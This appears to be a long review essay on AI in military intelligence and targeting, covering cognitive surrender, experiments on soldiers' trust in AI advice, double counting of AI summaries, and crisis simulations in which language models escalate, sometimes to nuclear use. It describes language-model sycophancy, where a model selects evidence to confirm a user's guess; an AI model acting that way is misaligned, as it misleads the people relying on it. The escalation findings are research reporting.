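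Fluent text may also discourage readers from thinking at all. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and deliberation. Unlike automation bias, cognitive surrender can occur even when the advice is excellent. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The original test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

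According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton business school argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That is a very broad claim to base on puzzles. It can also be hard to tell whether people who follow an AI's answer are surrendering their judgement or using it sensibly. In the multiple-choice part of Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants gave the same answer as the AI 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 39 per cent of the time, so people who knew little about the questions were right to defer.

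An analyst, by contrast, has other sources to consult and a senior colleague who will challenge the draft. But checking a paragraph about the convoy may take an hour, while anyone can check the price of the ball with a little arithmetic. Cognitive surrender is therefore most plausible in routine reporting under time pressure, and less plausible in a major assessment that several people will argue over.

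### Official wording

A language model can easily copy the form and style of an intelligence assessment, including numbered key judgements and the statement "We have high confidence in this assessment". When analysts write that statement, it means they have considered their sources and reasoning, but a model can produce it simply because such statements usually appear in these documents. Officers trained in what "high confidence" requires may be more easily misled than other readers, because they will assume that somebody met the requirement.

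The effect on analysts' confidence is hard to estimate, but Kumar's comparison of disaster reports showed a mismatch between form and content.

### When the model agrees with the user

An analyst who types "I think this is a resupply column" may get back mostly evidence of resupply. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its user, even at the expense of the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that it can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. The fault lies in how the software selects the evidence:

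- Unbiased evidence follows P(detail | what is really there).
- Sycophantic evidence follows P(detail | what the user believes).

Suppose an analyst is 70 per cent sure that the convoy carries supplies and otherwise suspects refugees. The chatbot picks three details from the observation post's report: the fuel drums, the covered loads and the rifles. If each is three times as likely with a supply column as with refugees, the odds of supplies rise from 7:3 to 189:3, or 98 per cent. For a colleague who is 70 per cent sure of refugees, the same chatbot could pick the passengers, the possible children and the driver's story. If those details were equally strong, the colleague would become 98 per cent sure of refugees. Both do the arithmetic correctly, but they treat details selected according to their own guess as a fair sample of the report.

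Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. In their model, each such user becomes more confident in their initial guess, but the users as a group get no closer to the truth.

They then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online. Each participant had to discover a rule about groups of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was simply that all three numbers are even, but it is tempting to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them another example. The groups differed in how the model chose it:

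| How the model chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |

Without special instructions, the model had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. The rise of 5.4 points is small. What matters more is the doubt these people never experienced, because those who saw random examples lost 57 points of confidence once their guesses stopped fitting. (The comparison isn't perfect. About 16 per cent of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of those whose guesses the model confirmed.)

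The experiment's task was abstract, nothing depended on the result, and the typical participant finished in under six minutes. Analysts have more at stake, and ODNI's standards require them to consider contrary information, so some will ask the chatbot for evidence against their view. That should help, but in the experiment only about half as many people found the rule when the model deliberately contradicted them as when they saw random examples. An analyst worried about sycophancy might do better to read ten randomly chosen reports from the valley road, or to ask about the convoy without mentioning any theory.

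### One report counted twice

Counting the same evidence twice also creates false certainty, and it can happen even if the software is completely neutral. Suppose the staff initially see a 10 per cent chance that the convoy is carrying ammunition. They then receive a report that is six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule says how far this should move them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

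A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, which is 6 out of 15, or 40 per cent.

An hour later a second document arrives with the same message, but it is an AI summary of the first report. The summary would exist whether or not there is ammunition in the trucks, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the estimate should stay at 40 per cent. If the staff treat the summary as new evidence, they multiply by 6 again and get 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. A third copy, counted the same way, would take the estimate to 216 to 9, or 96 per cent. One report would then have moved the claim on the British scale from a realistic possibility to highly likely to almost certain.

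In many real cases, the second document is only partly independent of the first. It might come from an analyst who read the first report but also spoke to a driver. If the conversation doubles the odds that the claim is true, they become 12 to 9, a probability of 57 per cent.

Analysts were mistaking one source for several long before AI, for example when several newspapers quoted the same unnamed official. AI makes this mistake easier because a language model can turn one report into a summary, a translation and a briefing paragraph, none of which shares a sentence with the original. The mistake affects analysts' confidence in an assessment as well as the likelihood they assign, because two documents look like broader evidence than one.

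PHIA (2025) requires British analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence for each judgement. This record would reveal double counting only if its references led back to the original report rather than to an AI summary.

### Soldiers with fifty articles

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes much closer to real analysis. The researchers recruited 30 serving soldiers studying for an intelligence degree in Munich and analysed the results of 29. Fourteen used a tool called deepCOM, whose AI used a set of documents to answer questions, summarised each document and marked the names, places and dates in it. The other 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search in place of the AI.

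The task for both groups was to brief a military leader on the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. They received 50 news articles that mentioned Syria and poison gas, some in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian, and about a third were useful for the task. Participants had 25 minutes to answer factual questions and cite sources, then five minutes to judge a list of statements, rating the likelihood of each on NATO's five-step scale and their confidence as high, medium or low. Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without AI or a time limit, taking 3 hours 49 minutes on average, and their answers served as the standard.

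| Measure | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on factual questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Distance from experts' likelihood ratings | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.047 |
| Distance from experts' confidence ratings | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The group with AI did clearly better on the factual questions, especially those with short answers, such as how many people were injured. On questions that needed an argument, the difference could have been due to chance. The AI group's likelihood ratings were also closer to the experts', but with so few people, a p-value of 0.047 is only modest evidence.

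The AI search tool did not raise participants' confidence in the sources. Nitzl and colleagues had expected better analysis to increase confidence, and suggest that it didn't because participants in both groups knew they had run out of time to read everything. Another explanation is that participants applied the scale correctly. The question asked how confident they were in their judgements given the quality of the information, and both groups had the same 50 articles, which a better search tool could not make more reliable.

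AI improved the work without making people more confident in their sources, which is reassuring, but this was only one small experiment. With 14 people in one group and 15 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a moderate rise in confidence. It compared ratings with expert opinion instead of the truth, so it did not measure calibration. One of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, an AI company.

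Two trick questions showed how the tool could have misled its users. One asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing", but the AI search answered both wrongly because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. An analyst who asks "What weapons are in the convoy?" could likewise get a wrong answer if the convoy has no weapons.

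This experiment also measured analytic confidence separately from likelihood. Steyvers and colleagues, like Batista and Griffiths, instead asked people how probable it was that an answer was right, which is closer to likelihood. Their results show that AI can make people too sure of a claim, but not whether a trained analyst would then rate the evidence "high" instead of "moderate".

Software can also distort an estimate by copying a phrase from one scale to another. "Highly likely" means more than 90 per cent on the version of NATO's scale that the soldiers used, but 80 to 90 per cent on the British one. If a model copied the phrase from a British assessment into a summary for a NATO headquarters, readers using NATO's scale would take the estimate to be higher than it was.

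### What senior officials wanted to know

The people who receive assessments may trust AI less than other sources. Hughes and colleagues ran an exercise for 16 senior British officials, using an election security scenario and evidence from an imaginary classifier. The officials questioned this evidence far more closely than they would normally question intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could explain, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. Most saw its output as a reason to investigate further, but not as enough for a high-stakes decision.

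The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making any decision. The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Their caution depended on knowing that AI was involved. Most of the analysts and officials whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought a finished assessment would rarely need to say more than that AI had been used. They reasoned that it is the analyst's job to allow for the system's errors, and that technical detail could overload a minister or give the tool too much weight. This is sensible if the analyst has good information about those errors. If not, the minister receives an ordinary-looking judgement and has no reason to ask about the classifier.

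Hughes and colleagues propose that technical staff summarize a model's test results, such as its error rates, for the analyst in two measures showing how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been. The analyst would combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence and use it to help choose the likelihood term and write the confidence statement. An official who wanted more detail could ask for a technical annex.

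The proposal would give analysts something more useful than a score of 0.62 alone, but each step discards information. A model that is usually excellent and occasionally terrible could get the same rating as one that is always mediocre, although a commander would want to handle them differently. The study recommended in April 2024 that PHIA write guidance on communicating this kind of uncertainty. PHIA's two standards, published in March 2025, do not mention AI. Internal guidance may exist, but under the published standards, each analyst has to decide how much weight to give a classifier's score.

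## Do military personnel over-trust AI advice or discount it?

An analyst who sees the label "military truck" on one of the fourteen vehicles could rely on it too much or too little. In the few direct experiments on military personnel, participants mostly kept to their own judgement or trusted human analysts more than AI, although most public debate is about over-reliance. These results count against the idea that soldiers automatically follow AI advice. They are weaker evidence about how soldiers would behave in war, because the AI was wrong about half the time in two of the three main experiments, and none of the three tracked participants over weeks of using the same system.

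### What counts as over-reliance

Psychologists began to study automation bias in the 1990s, often with simulated flying tasks. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some students monitored instruments with a computer aid that was usually but not always right, while others had no aid. The students without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to announce, which researchers call errors of omission. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

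Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't show how much they rely on it, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, because they might have given the same answer anyway. A common solution is to ask for an answer first, then show the advice and let the person change their mind. If an analyst has to decide whether a vehicle is military or civilian, there are four possible cases:

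| First answer | AI advice | What the final answer shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | Little, because the two agree |
| Right | Wrong | Changing it is over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeping it is under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Little, because the two agree |

Researchers haven't settled on how often people should accept AI advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several definitions of over-reliance. Under the simplest, people rely too much on advice if they accept it more often than it is right. A more demanding definition compares how often bad advice leads people to abandon a right answer with how often good advice leads them to correct a wrong one, which requires knowing what they thought before they saw the advice.

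### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants compared the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder ones, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training.

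People changed their answers most often on the advice of a well-trained human. When the adviser was still in training, they changed them more often for an AI than for a human, perhaps because they expected the human to make more mistakes at that stage. People with almost no experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced.

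Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice themselves.

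| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Coded as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following, wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians on either measure. The two sets of rates differ mainly in what they divide by. The lower ones divide by all the rounds counted, including those with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so about half the rounds should have had wrong advice. That would be 258 for the cadets and 796 for the civilians:

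- Cadets: 20 / 258 = 7.8%
- Civilians: 143 / 796 = 18.0%

These are close to the adjusted rates, which come from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice. The model adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Its estimates are fairly rough, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. The adjusted rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often officers follow wrong AI advice.

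### The 45 per cent

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals seem to include rounds in which the two agreed from the start. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. That makes about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the reported total is 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592.

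If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept their own was recorded as rejecting correct advice. The cadets' scores support this explanation. About 258 of their rounds had correct advice, and the paper codes 229 of these, or 89 per cent, as rejections. But a cadet could only really reject correct advice if their first answer was wrong, and in the practice rounds cadets were wrong 23 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 60 of the 258 first answers would have been wrong, so at most about 60 of the 229 could be real rejections.

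Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. That may be true, but these counts can't establish it. The similar percentages (44.4 and 45.1) also don't show that the two groups were equally averse to AI. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

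The counts of people who followed wrong advice are more reliable, because people can switch to the AI's answer only after giving a different one. But the rates still include rounds in which the participant and the AI made the same mistake. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, the cadets abandoned about 10 per cent of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the civilians about 35 per cent. These estimates are rough, since time pressure probably made first answers worse, but they suggest that the published rates understate both how readily people followed wrong advice and the gap between the groups.

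### Why the cadets did better

The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent and guessing would get 50. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so many of the civilians may have had good reason to follow the AI. The gap between the groups in following the AI remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

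The civilians also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because the task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. But they accept that exposure to newer tools explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. By May 2025, many students had seen a chatbot make something up, which few people had in 2022. That experience alone could have made the cadets more careful.

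The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were 72 per cent male and the civilians 43 per cent, and the civilians came from nine countries, not only the United States. The cadets volunteered through a course that gave them a little extra credit for taking part. A sample of American university students from the same month would have made a better comparison. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but say they can't prove it.

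The evidence that the cadets were selective is stronger. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The civilians showed no clear difference in either comparison. These figures come from the paper's discussion of its results; its summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, and the paper does not explain why. More cadets than civilians said they saw many beneficial uses for AI, but on balance the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed.

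Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it didn't help here because the "extensively tested" AI was wrong as often as the other one. Both were right half the time on a question with two possible answers, so their advice contained no information. A cadet who ignored every recommendation would have done as well on average as one who followed them all, or better if they could recognise the aircraft.

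### A replica of a targeting system

The largest study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Michael Gross, Ryan Shandler and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They planned to have participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

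Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants in a study approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

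The study is valuable because it had soldiers make a military decision with a realistic tool. But it compared trust in AI with trust in people, and soldiers can trust both too much. Suppose human analysts and an AI each propose strikes, half of which are justified in each case, and officers approve 80 per cent of the analysts' proposals and 70 per cent of the AI's. The officers would trust the AI less than they trust the analysts, but would still approve too many of its strikes.

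Greater caution about AI can also be reasonable. It counts as algorithm aversion only if the system was as good as the analysts. An officer who can't see why a system has chosen a house, and who knows that a family may be inside, has a good reason to hesitate. The effect of the extra detail is consistent with participants objecting more to the lack of an explanation than to the machine itself.

The findings seem to conflict with disputed press reports that Israeli officers took seconds to approve suggestions from a targeting system called Lavender. Both could be true, because people who doubt an AI in a survey may behave differently when other targets are waiting and their commander wants them approved.

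### Shoot or hold fire

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of experiments for the Australian Army in 2024 that used video instead of written intelligence. In the experiments, 81 trainee officers acted as gunners with a remote-controlled weapon. Each gunner was protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or something harmless. Some clips had correct labels like those image-recognition software draws, some had wrong labels and some had none.

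In the first round, with clear video, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need them, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with different people. The labels still had no significant effect. The trainees made the correct decision this often:

| Video | Correct labels | No labels | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
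| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The paper gives these figures for only half the clips, but they match its averages for all of them. With blurred video, trainees did best when the labels were wrong, presumably by chance. The first round had 54 people and the second only 27, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The trainees needed help with these decisions. In half the clips, the stranger had either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera. When the stranger wore military clothing and the clip was clear but wrongly labelled, the researchers' model gives a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision about the rifle and only 32 per cent about the camera. The trainees would therefore shoot the person with the camera about two times in three, or four times in five if the video was blurred. Correct labels could have warned them not to shoot,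 but did not significantly improve their decisions, possibly because the trainees ignored them.

The trainees had some reason to ignore the AI's labels. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter account of the same work by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, notes that the researchers had told the trainees the labels might be wrong. About half the labels were wrong. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, and most would have seen a mistake within two labelled clips. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time.

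The trainees judged their own decisions poorly. They remained confident even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred video than with clear video. After blurred clips, they said that the labels had harmed their decision in 45 per cent of responses about wrong labels, and that the labels had helped in 38 per cent of responses about correct labels, but neither effect is visible in their decisions.

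### What officers say about trust

That is a reason for caution about surveys that ask officers how far they trust AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They read about a fictional large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Each officer did this nine times, with the features of the technology and the results of its use varying at random. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

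| Feature or result | Average trust |
| --- | --- |
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared with humans | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when international rules governed it than when none did. It made no clear difference whether China, Russia or an American ally was using the same technology. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale for both the least precise and the fully autonomous systems.

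The survey measured officers' stated trust, not whether they would follow a recommendation. An officer who rates a system at 0.59 might still approve everything it proposes on a busy night. The descriptions also included the number of civilians killed, which nobody knows before approving a strike. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis.

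In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko warns that too little trust in AI can also create vulnerabilities, for instance by slowing the approval of targets.

### The USS Vincennes

Rejecting correct machine output can also lead to civilian deaths. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

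The US Navy's investigation suggests that the crew may have misread the system rather than distrusted it. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, but men in the ship's control room reported it descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. Someone who has already decided that an enemy is approaching can overlook correct data without consciously rejecting it. An experiment in which participants see one clear recommendation and answer yes or no wouldn't detect this kind of error.

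### What single decisions can't show

People tend to rely more on automation that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Similarly, in the visual search experiment by Moher and colleagues, wrong circles did harm only when the circles were usually right. The American and Australian experiments used AI that was wrong half the time, so they are poor tests of how much people would rely on good AI.

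It is difficult to test how military personnel respond to advice from an accurate AI. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, an officer who sees 12 recommendations has a 78 per cent chance (0.98 to the twelfth power) of seeing no mistakes. An experimenter would need about a thousand recommendations per participant to show each one 20 mistakes. It is much easier to build an unreliable AI for the experiment, but participants can learn within minutes to ignore it.

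Military staff may see a thousand recommendations in a few weeks. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war, or more than 340 a day. An officer who has checked 500 recommendations and found nothing wrong has good reason to check the next one less thoroughly, and may then miss the errors that remain. The three experiments could not show this effect because they tested only people's first impressions of a system.

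The studies didn't test tired people either. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20 minutes. Fatigue could make people approve recommendations without reading them, or reject anything that looks complicated. Which they do may depend on the design of the screen. For example, if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written reason, tired officers will probably approve.

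The studies gave participants different amounts of time to think. The aircraft task allowed only 7 or 10 seconds for each identification, but the time pressure ended after the tenth round. Some of the Australian trainees found their clips too slow to create any urgency. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think people with less time to look might have relied more on the labels.

Participants also answered as individuals, outside any chain of command. In practice, a lieutenant who rejects an AI's recommendation may have to justify that decision to the colonel who ordered the staff to use the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation could, through its procedures, instruct people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. A lieutenant who obeyed those procedures would follow bad advice without being personally biased, so a psychological test of lieutenants would not detect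 the problem. The researchers suggest studying whole teams instead.

Responsibility for a mistake could lead officers either to over-trust AI or to discount it. Dobos and colleagues describe the worry that people follow machines because it lets them share the blame. The Israeli results suggest the opposite, since participants were most reluctant to rely on AI when a strike would do the most collateral damage. But participants in that study did not face the prospect of an inquiry or of having killed someone.

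The American and Australian experiments also let people see the evidence. Cadets could compare the wings with the guide, and gunners could look at the stranger's hands. The results may not apply to a chatbot's paragraph, which is much harder to check than a label on a picture. The War College team that was slow to find the flaw in Donovan's plan had trusted fluent text.

The largest gap in the research concerns errors of omission, in which people miss something because the AI didn't flag it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure these errors, because participants who received no recommendation moved on to the next aircraft. The Israeli study didn't measure them either, because it asked about strikes that a person or a machine had already proposed. For example, software might draw boxes around thirteen of the fourteen vehicles on a road, and the analyst might never look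 at the last one, an ambulance. An experiment that asked the analyst to accept or reject each box would record thirteen correct decisions and miss the error.

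## Can a model, its supplier or an adversary tilt an assessment?

A system is tilted if its errors run mostly in one direction, for example if it mistakes refugees for supply columns much more often than the reverse. A system that makes both mistakes equally often is also inaccurate, but its errors tend to cancel out, while a tilted system's errors add up across thousands of users. The tilt can come from the model's training, from decisions by the company that supplies it, or from an enemy who corrupts what the model learns or reads. Researchers have measured tilt from training many times, usually by giving language models a simulated crisis and counting how often they escalate it. There is much less public evidence about tilt caused by suppliers or enemies.

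### The first crisis simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. One model played all eight countries in each game. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. They scored each action like this:

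score = 2^x − 4

Here x runs from 1 (a step that calms the conflict) to 6 (a nuclear attack), so scores run from −2 to 60. A country would need 30 calming steps to offset one nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at the start, and none clearly de-escalated over the two weeks, even in a scenario that began without an attack. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks made up about 7 per cent of GPT-4-Base's actions, and the model once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks made up 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none.

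The average score can mislead because the scoring adds up actions instead of averaging them. Llama-2-Chat took fewer than half as many actions as Claude 2 in the same scenario and scored slightly lower, although 2.6 per cent of its actions were violent, compared with 0.03 per cent of Claude's. The set-up also encouraged conflict, because the researchers gave some countries the goal of overturning the world order.

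*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national-security experts and three OpenAI models responded to a crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The 214 experts worked in 48 teams, and the models simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models resembled the experts less, with GPT-4 matching them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9.

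This study found mixed results on whether models are more aggressive than experts, although later papers sometimes cite it as showing that they are. When the researchers asked directly for a team's decision, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. Both models became more aggressive, and so closer to the experts, when they first wrote out a discussion between team members. GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts as the discussions got longer.

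Describing every team member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the models' choices. A headquarters that used one of these models to play a cautious enemy commander and then a reckless one might have seen much the same decisions from both.

### What the benchmarks found

Games take a long time to run, and because each move affects the next, it is hard to tell what caused a particular choice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, instead tested seven models on 400 short scenarios, each with a fixed set of answers to choose from. The researchers swapped in different countries to make more than 66,000 questions. A typical one asks whether a country should accept a border treaty it dislikes or send troops into the disputed area.

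GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force least often, and Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B most often. When given three answers to choose from, Llama 3.1 8B recommended force 26 percentage points more often than Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same company and family. A military that switched to the smaller model to save money could get quite different advice.

The recommendations also depended on which country the model was advising. When the only choices were to use force or not, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The options offered also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when it had two options, but when a threat was also an option, it usually recommended the threat instead.

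*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 151 nuclear scenarios and asked every question five times. In crises, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

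The models often gave a different answer when the researchers asked the same question again with the options in a new order:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
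| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The percentages are shares of the crisis questions. They mean that an officer who asks once can't tell whether the model would give the same recommendation again. Asking three times helps only a little. If a model recommends a threat 40 per cent of the time and restraint otherwise, three answers will all agree 28 per cent of the time (0.4³ + 0.6³), and the officer might then think the model gives that answer consistently.

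A model's answers can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model. It also recommended no escalation most often.

The country mattered here too, but the pattern differed from the one in 2025. Models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea (31 per cent) and least often when advising the United States (10 per cent). The two results are compatible, since the 2025 test was mostly about conventional force and this one was about nuclear weapons, but the first could not have been used to predict the second. Some of the differences between countries may reflect knowledge rather than bias. In a sample of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

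### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. The rules of the game explain much of this, so the results don't necessarily show that AI advisers favour nuclear war. The side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a big enough lead won the game, so making a concession would usually have led to a loss.

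The game also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide nuclear campaign in the other.

For a military staff, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models because it held back while they advanced. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. The sample is also small, at 21 games.

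### Do newer models behave differently?

These studies show no clear trend in aggression across model generations. GPT-4 was calmer than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' games, but GPT-4o was in some ways more aggressive than GPT-4 in Lamparth and colleagues' games. None of the studies ran the same test on every generation.

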